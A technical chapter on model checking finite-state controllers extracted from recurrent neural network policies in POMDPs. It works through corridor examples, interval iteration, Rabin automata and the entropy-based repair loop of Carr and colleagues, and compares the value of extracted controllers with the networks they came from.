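Running an extracted controller in the POMDP gives the induced Markov chain, whose states are pairs $\langle s,n\rangle$ of a model state and a memory node. Because this chain is finite, the probability of reaching the goal can be computed by solving a system of linear equations.

### From the controller to the chain

The transition formula is simplest when each model state $s$ always produces the same observation $z$. The chain then moves from $\langle s,n\rangle$ to $\langle s',n'\rangle$ with probability

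$$P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle) = \sum_{a \in A} \alpha(a \mid n,z)\; T(s,a,s')\; \delta(n' \mid n,z,a).$$

The three factors are the probabilities that the controller chooses $a$, that this action leads to $s'$, and that the controller moves to $n'$. The formula sums over the actions because several of them may lead to the same pair. In an example from *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017), the controller chooses an action with probability 0.5, the action leads to the new state with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its node with probability 0.5. The transition therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

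With noisy sensors, a state can produce several observations. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, therefore also sum over the observations, weighting each by its probability in $s$. They let the controller draw its action and next node jointly, which suits the controllers that Alergia produces. If the observation also depends on the last action, as in the definition by Kaelbling and colleagues, the pair $\langle s,n\rangle$ doesn't determine the observation's distribution. Adding the latest observation to the model state solves this problem. Each state then has a fixed observation and the simple formula applies, but the model is larger.

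A model checker needs to build only the reachable pairs of process state and memory node. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, which starts from the initial state, repeatedly adds successors, and stops when no new states appear. The model checker can treat two entries as the same state only if they agree on everything that affects the future. For an induced chain, this includes the memory node, because a controller can act differently in the same process state depending on its node.

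### The equations

Let $x(s,n)$ be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from $\langle s,n\rangle$. It satisfies three rules:

- $x(s,n) = 1$ if $s$ is a goal state;
- $x(s,n) = 0$ if no path leads from $\langle s,n\rangle$ to the goal;
- otherwise, $x(s,n) = \sum_{s',n'} P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\, x(s',n')$.

The second rule prevents a spurious answer. If a robot is stuck in one place forever, the third rule alone gives $x = x$, which any number satisfies. A search through the chain's graph finds such pairs first, and the remaining equations then have exactly one solution (Katoen, 2018, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*).

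The only change needed for a requirement such as "no collision until the goal" is to make collision states absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves them. A run that collides then cannot reach the goal and counts as a failure.

Similar equations give the expected rewards, with each pair's immediate reward added to the right-hand side and the target's value set to 0. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard the convention that a run that never reaches the target has an infinite total reward. Under this convention, even a one-in-a-million chance of never reaching the charging dock makes the expected energy use infinite.

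### A corridor with three identical cells

This constructed example is small enough to solve by hand. A robot starts in the first of three corridor cells, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, which look identical to it. The action "go" moves it to the next cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is, except in $c_3$, where "go" causes a crash. The action "turn" reaches the goal from $c_3$ and causes a crash anywhere else. The goal and the crash are absorbing. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.8.

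The network has one hidden unit, which starts at $h = 0$ and becomes $h/2 + 1/2$ after each action. The network turns when $h$ is at least 0.7 and goes otherwise. The hidden state is 0, then 0.5, then 0.75, so the network always goes twice and then turns. It succeeds if both moves work, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

To extract a controller, divide the range from 0 to 1 into four equal cells, each including its lower end, and let the midpoint represent the cell. Applying the network's rules to each midpoint gives the whole table:

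| Node | Range of $h$ | Midpoint | Action | New $h$ | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | go | 0.5625 | $n_3$ |
| $n_2$ | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | go | 0.6875 | $n_3$ |
| $n_3$ | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | go | 0.8125 | $n_4$ |
| $n_4$ | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | turn | 0.9375 | $n_4$ |

The controller starts in $n_1$, which contains $h = 0$, and never visits $n_2$. Five model states (three cells, the goal and the crash) and four nodes make 20 possible pairs. Exploring from the start gives the following:

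1. From $\langle c_1,n_1\rangle$, "go" leads to $\langle c_2,n_3\rangle$ with probability 0.9 and to $\langle c_1,n_3\rangle$ with probability 0.1.
2. From $\langle c_2,n_3\rangle$, "go" leads to $\langle c_3,n_4\rangle$ with probability 0.9 and to $\langle c_2,n_4\rangle$ with probability 0.1.
3. From $\langle c_1,n_3\rangle$, "go" leads to $\langle c_2,n_4\rangle$ with probability 0.9 and to $\langle c_1,n_4\rangle$ with probability 0.1.
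4. In $n_4$ the robot turns, reaching the goal from $c_3$ and crashing in $c_1$ and $c_2$.

With the goal and the crash, the chain has eight reachable states. The goal is out of reach from the crash, $\langle c_1,n_4\rangle$, $\langle c_2,n_4\rangle$ and $\langle c_1,n_3\rangle$, so their values are 0. The rest follow by working backwards:

$$\begin{aligned}
x(c_3,n_4) &= 1\\
x(c_2,n_3) &= 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9\\
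x(c_1,n_1) &= 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81
\end{aligned}$$

Since 0.81 is at least 0.8, the controller satisfies the requirement.

With only two cells, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75. In the lower node the robot goes, and the new hidden state, 0.625, lies in the upper cell. That cell's midpoint is above 0.7, so the robot turns. It has made only one move by then and is in $c_1$ or $c_2$, so it always crashes. The probability of success is 0, and the controller violates the requirement. The network goes at 0.5 and turns at 0.75, but both values lie in the upper cell, so the midpoint rule makes the robot turn at both.

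One could instead set the upper node's action by the frequencies in recorded runs of the network. Every run visits this node twice, going once and turning once, so the controller goes or turns with probability 0.5 each. It stays in the upper node from then on. Let $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ be the probabilities of success from the three cells in the upper node. In $c_3$, turning succeeds and going fails. In the other two cells, turning fails and going may leave the robot where it was, so their unknowns appear on both sides:

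$$\begin{aligned}
y_3 &= 0.5\\
y_2 &= 0.5\,(0.9\,y_3 + 0.1\,y_2) \;\Rightarrow\; y_2 = 0.225/0.95 \approx 0.2368\\
y_1 &= 0.5\,(0.9\,y_2 + 0.1\,y_1) \;\Rightarrow\; y_1 = 0.45\,y_2/0.95 \approx 0.1122
\end{aligned}$$

The robot makes its first move in the lower node, so the overall probability is $0.9\,y_2 + 0.1\,y_1 \approx 0.224$. This is better than 0 but far below 0.8, so this controller fails as well. It has the right action frequencies in the upper node but does not preserve the order of the actions.

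### From a number to a verdict

*Property Specification*, in the manual for the PRISM model checker, describes two kinds of query. `P=?` returns the probability itself, while a query with a threshold, such as `P>0.5`, returns true or false for the initial state. If a model has several initial states, the threshold must hold from all of them. Computing the probability is usually useful even when the requirement is a threshold, because policies that score 0.79 and 0.224 both fail a requirement of "at least 0.8" but need different amounts of repair.

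For large chains, model checkers often approximate the solution by value iteration. This method starts with 1 for the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equations repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. In the corridor with four nodes, the start has value 0 after two rounds and 0.81 after three.

The standard rule is to stop value iteration when the values barely change between rounds, but Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that the result can then be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose each step from a state leads to a crash with probability $10^{-7}$, to the goal with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise back to the same state. The probability of eventually crashing is 0.5, but the estimate starts at 0 and rises only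 to $10^{-7}$ after one round. With a stopping threshold of $10^{-6}$, value iteration stops there, and a controller that crashes half the time passes the requirement "crash with probability at most 0.1".

Interval iteration avoids this by also approaching the answer from above, using a second set of values that start at 1 except in states that cannot reach the target. In the example, the upper value is still $1 - 10^{-7}$ after one round, so the gap is almost 1 and the calculation continues. When it stops, the true probability lies between the two values. If the requirement is "at least 0.8", a lower value of 0.8 or more proves that it holds, and an upper value below 0.8 proves that it does not. If 0.8 lies between them, the check is inconclusive and needs higher precision.

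Floating-point arithmetic can still make these bounds wrong, since computers round most fractions. Kohlen and colleagues therefore round every lower value down and every upper value up. They proved their implementation correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof, and built it into the model checker mcsta. Another option is exact arithmetic with fractions. In an example from Storm's documentation, the ordinary calculation for a simulated die gives 0.1666666667, while the exact option can confirm 1/6. The corridor would need exact arithmetic if the requirement were "at least 0.81". The controller meets this threshold exactly, but 0.9 has no finite binary representation, so a rounded result could fall on either side.

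Even if an algorithm is correct, its implementation may contain a programming error or rely on a faulty library. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore extended Storm to produce certificates, which a separate program can check without repeating the calculation. To certify an upper bound on a Markov chain, Storm supplies a number for every state, with 1 for the target. The separate program applies the equations once, and if no number increases, all of them are valid upper bounds. For a lower bound, no number may decrease, but a state where the robot is stuck forever could be given the number 1 and still pass this test. The certificate therefore also includes distances showing that every state with a positive number has a path to the target. In the corridor, the numbers 0.81, 0.9 and 1 along the successful path, with distances of 3, 2 and 1 steps, certify the lower bound of 0.81.

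### Properties that need an automaton

In the corridor, the first visit to the goal or the crash settles the outcome, so the chain needs no record of earlier events. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that the same holds for any formula with a single "until" or "eventually" over labels of states. But if the robot must visit two places in either order, the outcome on reaching one depends on whether it has already visited the other, and the model state and memory node may not record this.

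The missing record is supplied by a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the model states one by one and has exactly one next state for each set of labels. Its acceptance condition is a set of pairs of state sets, which Ahmadi and colleagues call "repeat" and "avoid". A run is accepted if, for at least one pair, the automaton enters some "repeat" state infinitely often and every "avoid" state only finitely often. In the pair $(L,K)$, Carr and colleagues use $L$ for the "repeat" set, whereas Bouton and colleagues use $K$.

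For the patrol formula $\square(\lozenge A \wedge (A \rightarrow \lozenge B))$ from the background section, with $A$ and $B$ in different places, three automaton states are enough: "looking for $A$", "looking for $B$" and "lap complete". Reading $A$ moves the automaton from the first to the second, and reading $B$ then moves it to the third. From there it goes to "looking for $B$" if the next label is $A$ and to "looking for $A$" otherwise. The only "repeat" state is "lap complete", and the "avoid" set is empty, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs with infinitely many laps. Requiring the robot to eventually stay in its dock for good needs an "avoid" set containing only "outside the dock".

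Every LTL formula has such an automaton, and existing programs can construct it. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the number of labels, but heuristics usually keep it manageable.

The product of the automaton and the POMDP is a larger POMDP with states $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the automaton's state. Its transition probabilities are

$$T'\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q' = \Delta(q, L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

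where $L(s')$ is now the set of labels of $s'$ and $\Delta$ is the automaton's transition function. In this version, which follows Katoen, the automaton reads the label of the state just entered, so it has to read the label of the starting state before the first step. Bouton and colleagues use the label of the state being left instead. Mixing the two conventions makes the automaton read the first label twice, which can change the verdict on a formula with "next".

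The observations stay the same, so the controller doesn't see $q$ and behaves as before. The automaton only keeps a record and changes no probabilities. Running the controller in the product gives a chain over triples $\langle s,q,n\rangle$. Its probability of satisfying the formula follows in three steps:

1. Find the recurrent classes, the sets of states that the chain can never leave once it has entered and within which every state is reachable from every other. A run of a finite chain ends up in one of them with probability 1 and then visits all its states infinitely often.
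2. Mark a class as accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a "repeat" state and no "avoid" state.
3. Compute the probability of reaching an accepting class, using the reachability equations.

Bouton et al. and Carr et al. describe the target sets as maximal end components. These are the largest sets of states in which some choice of actions can keep the system for ever while every state remains reachable from every other. In a Markov chain, which has no choice of actions, they are the recurrent classes. Computing them before fixing the controller can give too high a probability. For example, a robot may reach a region where it could patrol for ever, but stay at $A$ under its actual controller.

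In a small example from Katoen, a Markov chain simulates a die by tossing a fair coin. The property is that the first toss is tails and the result is 1 or 3, with at most five tails in total. The automaton in the product must count the tails because the chain doesn't. Solving the product gives a probability of 5/16, slightly less than the 1/3 without the limit on tails. An ordinary finite automaton, without Rabin pairs, is enough for properties like this one, which a finite part of the run decides.

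### Sound but incomplete

The verdict is sound for this controller on this model, up to the solver's numerical precision, but it may not carry over to the original network. In the corridor, the result of 0.81 depends on "go" working with probability 0.9, on the robot starting in $c_1$, and on the table exactly as written. If "go" worked only 85 per cent of the time, the same controller would succeed with probability 0.7225 and fail the requirement.

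The search for a controller is incomplete, because a failed check rules out only the controller it examined. In the corridor, both two-cell controllers fail but the four-cell controller succeeds.

Junges and colleagues show how to examine many controllers at once. They replace the unknown action and update probabilities by parameters, so that each transition probability becomes a polynomial. One such family in the corridor keeps the lower node as it is and lets the upper node go with probability $p$ and turn otherwise. Solving the equations with $p$ in place of 0.5 gives a probability of success of

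$$\frac{0.81\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-0.1p)^2}.$$

Its maximum is 0.225, at $p = 10/19$, so no value of $p$ makes this design adequate. The frequencies from the recorded runs were nearly the best choice.

With a parameter for every free action and update probability, the same construction covers all controllers with a given number of nodes. It is then decidable whether any of them meets the requirement, but the problem is NP-hard even for a single node. If no two-node controller meets the requirement, a three-node controller still might, and because the general problem is undecidable, no algorithm can always determine when to stop adding nodes.

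## When the property fails: more memory or more training

A controller can fail its check because the extraction lost information stored in the network's memory, in which case adding memory nodes may repair it. But the network may also have learned the task badly. Extra nodes then only reproduce its mistakes more accurately, and the network needs more training. The failed check alone does not distinguish these two causes. Carr and colleagues (2021) choose between the two repairs by measuring how random the controller's decisions are in the situations where it fails.

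### The repair loop

The loop needs a POMDP, a property, a trained network, a limit on the controller's memory and a threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1. It runs as follows:

1. Extract a controller and check it. Stop if it satisfies the property.
2. Collect the critical pairs, which are the pairs of model state and memory node from which the controller does too badly.
3. Average the entropy, a measure of randomness, of the controller's action choices at these pairs.
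4. If the average is at most $\eta$ and the memory is below its limit, increase the memory by one step and return to 1.
5. Otherwise, generate new training runs that start from the critical states, retrain the network and return to 1.

A controller that has reached its memory limit therefore always leads to retraining, whatever its entropy.

Finding the critical pairs takes little extra work, because the model checker has already computed the probability of success from every pair. A second threshold determines what counts as "too badly". Carr and colleagues let this threshold vary from state to state in their 2019 version of the loop, so a controller can satisfy its property from the start and still have critical pairs. If the property needs an automaton, each pair also includes the automaton's state, which shows at what stage of the task the controller fails.

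The entropy of an action distribution $\mu$ is

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a)\,\log_{|A|}\mu(a),$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Actions with probability 0 contribute nothing. Taking the logarithm to base $|A|$ puts the result between 0, when the controller always chooses the same action, and 1, when all actions are equally likely. The loop compares $\eta$ with the average

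$$\bar H = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\langle s,n\rangle \in C} H\big(\alpha(n,z_s)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of critical pairs, $z_s$ is the observation in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the controller's action rule.

The rule is based on the idea that a well-trained network should have a clear preference when a decision matters. If the probabilities are nearly uniform, the network is probably extrapolating from inputs it has rarely seen, and more data should help. If the decisions are firm but the controller still fails, it may lack the memory to tell different situations apart. In the five-state example from the background section, the one-node controller that always chooses "up" has two critical pairs, both with entropy 0. With $\eta = 0.5$, the loop adds a node, and the two-node controller satisfies the property.

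The 2020 paper contains two versions of the rule. In their outline, Carr and colleagues add memory when the entropy is high, but their later explanation and worked example match the 2021 version.

### Training data from an agent that sees the state

The network in this loop learns by imitation. Carr and colleagues first solve the model as if the agent could see the state, which is feasible even with millions of states. They sample runs of the resulting policy, replace each recorded state with its observation, and train the network to predict the recorded actions. For an obstacle-avoidance task, they used about 1,500 samples on a 4 × 4 grid and about a million on a 20 × 20 grid. The network predicted the actions with an accuracy between 0.84 and 0.90.

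They call this approach QMDP, after a known approximation for POMDPs. Let $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s,a)$ be the best value the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if it can see the state throughout. QMDP averages these values over the belief $b$:

$$Q_a(b) = \sum_{s \in S} b(s)\,Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(s,a).$$

The QMDP formula allows for uncertainty about the present state but assumes that it disappears at the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. In the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, listening at a belief of 0.5 has a QMDP value of −1 + 10 = 9, while opening either door has a value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. QMDP selects listening, but only because waiting a step incurs a penalty of just 1 and the formula assumes that the tiger's location will then be known.

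An agent that can see the tiger never listens, and the sampled runs appear to come from an agent that sees the true state. In the sample data for the five-state example, two runs begin with "up" and one with "down", although all three begin with the same observation. A network trained on them chooses "up" with probability 0.67 and "down" with 0.33 at the first step. These probabilities reflect how often each action suits the true state, which the network can't see.

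This causes problems in RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a rover moves over a grid of good and bad rocks and earns a reward for drilling the good ones. The rover doesn't know which rocks are good, but its "check" action gives a noisy reading of a chosen rock. An agent that sees the state drives straight to the good rocks, so "check" never appears in the training data and the network has no examples of it to imitate. In these data, the rover also drills some rocks and ignores others for no reason visible in the observations. To get usable results, Carr and colleagues forced the rover to check the nearest rock from time to time, a remedy they describe as far from optimal.

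### Retraining from the critical states

In 2020, Carr and colleagues generated the new data by starting the state-seeing policy from the critical states. The 2019 and 2021 versions also change the policy that produces the runs, using a linear program for each observation $z$ at which an action can lead to a critical state:

$$\max_{\pi(z)}\ \min_{s \in O^{-1}(z)} p_s \quad\text{where}\quad p_s = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(z)(a) \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,p^*(s').$$

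Here $O^{-1}(z)$ is the set of states that produce $z$, and $\pi(z)(a)$ is the new probability of taking action $a$ on seeing $z$. These probabilities are the unknowns, and they must be non-negative and add up to 1. $T$ is the transition function, and $p^*(s')$ is the probability of success from $s'$ found in the last check. So $p_s$ is the probability of success from $s$ if the agent uses the new action probabilities for one step and then continues as before. The program maximises the smallest $p_s$, which shifts probability away from actions that lead to critical states. This can be written as an ordinary linear program by maximising an extra variable $t$ subject to $t \leq p_s$ for every $s$ in $O^{-1}(z)$.

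This form suits a property that sets a lower bound on a probability. For an upper bound, such as a limit on the risk of a crash, the program must minimise the largest $p_s$ instead. The 2019 paper defines critical states for an upper bound but gives the program for a lower bound.

The two-cell corridor controller with frequency-based actions is a small test case. The three cells look identical, so the program has to find a single probability $p$ of going for all of them. With the upper node's earlier values as $p^*$, the probabilities to compare are $0.224p$ in $c_1$, $0.474p$ in $c_2$ and $1-p$ in $c_3$. The smallest of these is largest at $p \approx 0.82$, where it is 0.18, compared with 0.11 at the controller's present $p = 0.5$. But if the controller used 0.82 in its upper node, its overall probability of success would fall from 0.224 to 0.144. The program chooses a high $p$ because $c_1$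 is the worst cell, even though the robot is still there only one time in ten after its first move.

Carr and colleagues acknowledge that this local change doesn't solve the overall problem, and they use the new probabilities only to generate training runs. Because these probabilities depend on the observation, the runs rely less on information that the network lacks. But the program can't restore a missing information-gathering action. Checking a rock changes neither the rover's position nor the rocks, so it raises $p_s$ only if the current controller already acts on the reading.

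### Learning from rewards instead

In Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating an agent that sees the state. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and limits how much the policy changes at each update. The network chooses its actions from observations alone, so if checking a rock leads to better drilling, training can reinforce the check.

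A policy trained by reinforcement learning can still fail the property for other reasons. The benchmarks give few rewards, so Hudák and colleagues added artificial ones during training, such as 40 points for reaching the target. They also had to discount future rewards, although the properties are undiscounted. A discount factor of 0.99 changed the best policy significantly and 0.999 made training unstable, so they used 0.995. The final check uses the original property, without the artificial rewards or the discount.

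For hidden-model POMDPs, they also feed failures back into training. After each extraction, they find the model on which the controller does worst and add it to the training set. Each model gets 40 per cent as many simulators as the one added after it, so the newest gets the most. On a drone benchmark with 3,200 models, when they added random models instead, training became unstable and the controller's worst value fell far below the network's estimated performance.

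### What the loop achieved

The evidence for Carr and colleagues' loop dates from 2019 to 2021. They ran ten iterations in each experiment, even if the property already held. As the network trained on data from critical states, the number of critical states fell and the value rose, generally with little improvement after eight iterations. They didn't compare these runs with retraining on the same amount of ordinary data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from starting at the critical states.

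More memory also helped up to a point. In most benchmarks the gains levelled off at six to eight nodes, and Carr and colleagues usually set the limit at eight. In the 4 × 4 obstacle task, two nodes were enough. Each of these results is the best of ten iterations, so a single extraction could do worse. In the 2019 experiments, where Carr and colleagues wrote the memory updates by hand, extra nodes could lower performance. On a 10 × 10 grid, the probability of success rose from 0.79 without memory to 0.85 with four nodes, then fell to 0.81 with eight.

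Including the automaton's state in the critical pairs and training data helped with tasks that have stages. When the robot had to keep travelling between two places on slippery ground, the probability of success rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on a 4 × 4 grid and from 0.89 to 0.91 on a 5 × 5 grid. The change made no clear difference to the obstacle task, which needs no automaton.

None of these experiments isolates the entropy rule, for instance by comparing it with a loop that always adds memory first. Carr and colleagues did find that entropy fell as the network trained on more data. With little data, controllers with more nodes tended to make more random decisions, but with plenty of data their decisions were less random. High entropy can therefore also be a sign of too few nodes, which the rule doesn't allow for.

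### Where the entropy rule goes wrong

The two-cell corridor controller is such a case. Its probability of success is below the required 0.8 from all four pairs where the robot still has a decision to make. The entropy is 0 at the pair in the lower node and 1 at the three pairs in the upper node, so the average is 0.75. This exceeds $\eta = 0.5$, so the loop retrains the network. But the network already succeeds with probability 0.81 and never chooses at random. The controller is random only because two hidden states with different actions share its upper node. More runs would still give the two actions equal frequencies. Retraining could help only if it happened to move the two hidden states into different nodes.

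The result also depends on how the extraction fills in the action rule. With the midpoint rule, the two-cell controller has an entropy of 0, and the loop correctly adds memory.

Even the number of available actions can affect whether the loop adds memory. If the robot had two more actions that it never used, the logarithm would have base 4, so an equal split between going and turning would have an entropy of 0.5 instead of 1. The average would fall to 0.375 and the loop would add memory, although the controller would behave exactly as before.

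High entropy can also be the best choice for a controller with too little memory. In the upper node of the two-cell controller, the best probability of going is 10/19, which gives an entropy of 0.998. Always going and always turning both give a success probability of 0, so retraining to lower this node's entropy would make the controller worse. Some training methods also encourage randomness. Hudák and colleagues add a small entropy reward to PPO so that the network keeps exploring, and an entropy threshold chosen for an imitation-trained network may not suit theirs.

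Low entropy can be equally misleading. If the corridor network had learned to turn at every step, every controller extracted from it would crash with entropy 0, and the loop would add memory until it reached the limit and then retrain. The opposite mistake, retraining when the controller needs more memory, is harder to escape because the loop never adds memory while entropy stays high. Retraining also takes a lot of time. In one run on the 5 × 5 obstacle task, Carr and colleagues spent 66 per cent of the time on training and about 2 per cent on finding critical pairs and checking entropy.

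### Looking inside the nodes

Simulating the network itself is a quick first test. With 2,000 runs, an estimate near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.009, which is small enough to clearly distinguish the corridor network from a controller with a value of 0.224. If the network also falls well short of the requirement, more nodes are unlikely to help.

If the network does much better than the controller, the next step is to compare the network's own actions at the hidden states that share a node. Suppose a node contains $k$ recorded hidden states with the same observation, and the network's action distributions there are $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$. If the controller uses their average $\bar\mu$, its entropy splits into two parts:

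$$H(\bar\mu) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(\mu_i) + D.$$

The sum gives the network's own average randomness. The remainder $D$, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distributions disagree. It is 0 only if they are all the same. The comparison needs access to the hidden states but no further training, and it gives a clearer basis for choosing a repair:

| Case | Network's own entropy | Disagreement $D$ | Entropy rule | Better repair |
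|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper node of the two-cell corridor controller | 0 | 1 | retrain | add nodes |
| First step of the five-state example, trained on the sample runs | 0.92 | 0 | retrain | use runs whose actions don't depend on the unseen state |
| Corridor network that always turns | 0 | 0 | add nodes | retrain |

A large $D$ at a critical pair also identifies which node to split. The memory updates need the same comparison, because hidden states that produce the same action now can still lead to different behaviour later. A difference of this kind caused the conflicting table entries in the tiger network. If many hidden states in a node lead to different next nodes on the same input, the node needs splitting even if $D$ is 0.

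One can test whether limited memory is the cause even without access to the original network's hidden states. Hudák and colleagues did this on avoid-large, a set of 7,056 models, where the gap between the network and the extracted controller grew as the network improved. They removed the discrete layer from the imitating network, so that it could use continuous memory, and trained it again. The retrained network performed as well as the original, which showed that the memory limit, not the imitation training, had caused the gap.

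## How far the controller departs from the network

The repair loop stops as soon as a controller satisfies the property. The model checker examines the controller and the model but not the network, so the network may still violate the property.

### A passing controller and a failing network

The corridor example produces this outcome if the network turns when its hidden state is at least 0.8 instead of 0.7. The hidden state still runs through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the network now outputs "go" three times before it turns. If the first two moves both work, the robot is in $c_3$ and the third "go" causes a crash. The network succeeds only if exactly one of the first two moves works and the third also works, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.162.

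The extraction gives the same four-cell controller whether the threshold is 0.7 or 0.8, because only the highest midpoint, 0.875, is above either value. The model checker therefore computes 0.81 again, and the controller meets the requirement of "at least 0.8" even though the network falls far short of it. The error is in node $n_4$, which contains both 0.75, where the network goes, and 0.875, where it turns.

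Adding nodes doesn't necessarily reveal the error. With eight equal cells, the third hidden state falls in the cell from 0.75 to 0.875, whose midpoint is 0.8125, so the controller still turns too early and its value is still 0.81. With sixteen cells, the relevant midpoint is 0.78125, the controller goes a third time, and its value drops to 0.162. Someone who checked the extraction by doubling the cells from four to eight would get the same value twice and might wrongly conclude that the extraction was accurate.

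The two-cell controllers instead gave values that were too low, 0 and 0.224, for a network that succeeds with probability 0.81. Carr and colleagues warn that "the guarantees do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy", where RNN stands for recurrent neural network. Koul and colleagues objected similarly to older extraction methods, whose machines they regarded as mere proxies for the network.

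In the original corridor, the guarantee does transfer to the network because, with the threshold at 0.7, the network and the four-cell controller choose the same action at every step of every possible run. The network's value is therefore also exactly 0.81. For larger networks, nobody can check every run by hand, so the difference between network and controller has to be measured.

### Measured losses

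Hudák and colleagues estimated the value of their trained networks by simulation and compared it with the exact value of the extracted controllers. For each benchmark, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and applied both of their extraction methods to each. The table shows interquartile means, which average the middle half of the ten results. Higher values are better in every row. Two benchmark names begin with "network", which refers there to the model, not the policy.

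| Benchmark | Measure | Network (estimated) | Alergia controller | Gumbel-softmax controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | reward | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | reward | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | reward | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | reward | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | probability | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | probability | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
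| drone-2-8-1 | probability | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Gumbel-softmax controllers, with only three nodes each, lose between 1 and 5 per cent of the network's value on the reward benchmarks and at most 0.03 on the probability benchmarks. Alergia's controllers lose about 4 to 10 per cent on the reward benchmarks. These losses are small for policies with so little memory, but they can change whether a policy meets a requirement. A typical network would meet a requirement that the drone succeed with probability at least 0.6, but a typical controller would not. On intercept-16, the probability of success drops from 1.00 for the networks to 0.98 for Alergia's controllers, so the controllers fail at least three times as often, even allowing for rounding.

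An individual extraction can lose more than the table shows, because the interquartile mean leaves out the worst results. On maze-10, the middle half of the Gumbel-softmax controllers' values spans 0.47, more than the average loss of 0.32.

The network figures are also estimates. Hudák and colleagues ran 512 simulations in parallel for about 600 steps, starting a new run whenever one finished, which usually gave over two thousand runs. For a single drone network with a value of 0.61, two thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.011, so a gap of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to chance. They counted unfinished runs as failures, which can make a network look slightly worse than it is and the gap slightly smaller. But some of the loss may come from removing illegal actions before extraction rather than from the discretisation.

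They also simulated the extracted controllers and got estimates close to the computed values. This check takes little effort, and because the correct value for a controller is known, a clear mismatch would point to an error in the simulator or in the model checker's input.

Older results on Atari games vary much more. Koul and colleagues' Breakout network scored 773. Inserting the bottlenecks reduced its score to between 25 and 85, depending on their widths, and further training raised it only to between 377 and 423. The Space Invaders network's score fell from 1,820 to between 365 and 520, then recovered to between 1,040 and 1,430. The Pong, Bowling and Freeway networks ended with no loss in score. Widening the hidden-state bottleneck did not help in Breakout, where the two 128-unit versions had the lowest final scores.

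A controller can match the network's value and still behave differently. Danesh and colleagues studied a Space Invaders machine with 102 decision points, where the next node depends on the observation. They kept only one branch at each, so the resulting policy ignored the screen, yet the score stayed at 1,820. This works because the game is deterministic. If the aliens moved at random, the two policies could have very different scores. Similarly, a controller that reaches the goal as often as the network may take longer or pass closer to obstacles, so a match on one property doesn't establish a match on another.

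Carr and colleagues give no comparable figures. Their result tables list values for extracted controllers and for other methods' policies, but not for the network itself. For example, their controller for the obstacle task on a 4 × 4 grid succeeds with probability 0.92. The network may have had the same success probability, or it may have had 0.99, in which case the extraction lost 0.07. Their accuracy figures of 0.84 to 0.90 compare the network with its training data, not with the controller, so they don't show whether the extraction changed the value.

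### One controller for many models

The losses are larger when a single policy has to work across a whole set of POMDPs. The network's hidden state then has to reflect both where the agent is and how the environment behaves, so replacing it with a few nodes loses more information. On moving-obstacles, a set of 400 models with up to 262,000 states each, Hudák and colleagues found that the Gumbel-softmax controllers reached a typical worst-case value of −86.86, compared with −158.98 for Alergia's. The Gumbel-softmax extractions were more stable because that method keeps improving the same imitating network, whereas Alergia starts from scratch at each round of training.

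Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Hudák and colleagues evaluated the network on the models used for training, but the controller on whichever model in the whole set was worst for it, so even an exact copy of the network could score lower than the original.

This problem doesn't affect Hudák and colleagues' experiment on avoid-large, where they compared policies on the same training models and traced the gap to limited memory. The Gumbel-softmax controllers used an average of 8.8 nodes out of a maximum of ten. They report no such test on moving-obstacles, where the cause could be different.

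### Why agreement at single steps is not enough

Counting how often the controller chooses the network's action measures fidelity without reference to value, but the resulting share can be misleadingly high. In the altered corridor, a controller that follows the network's runs agrees with more than two-thirds of the network's actions, yet the two have values of 0.81 and 0.162.

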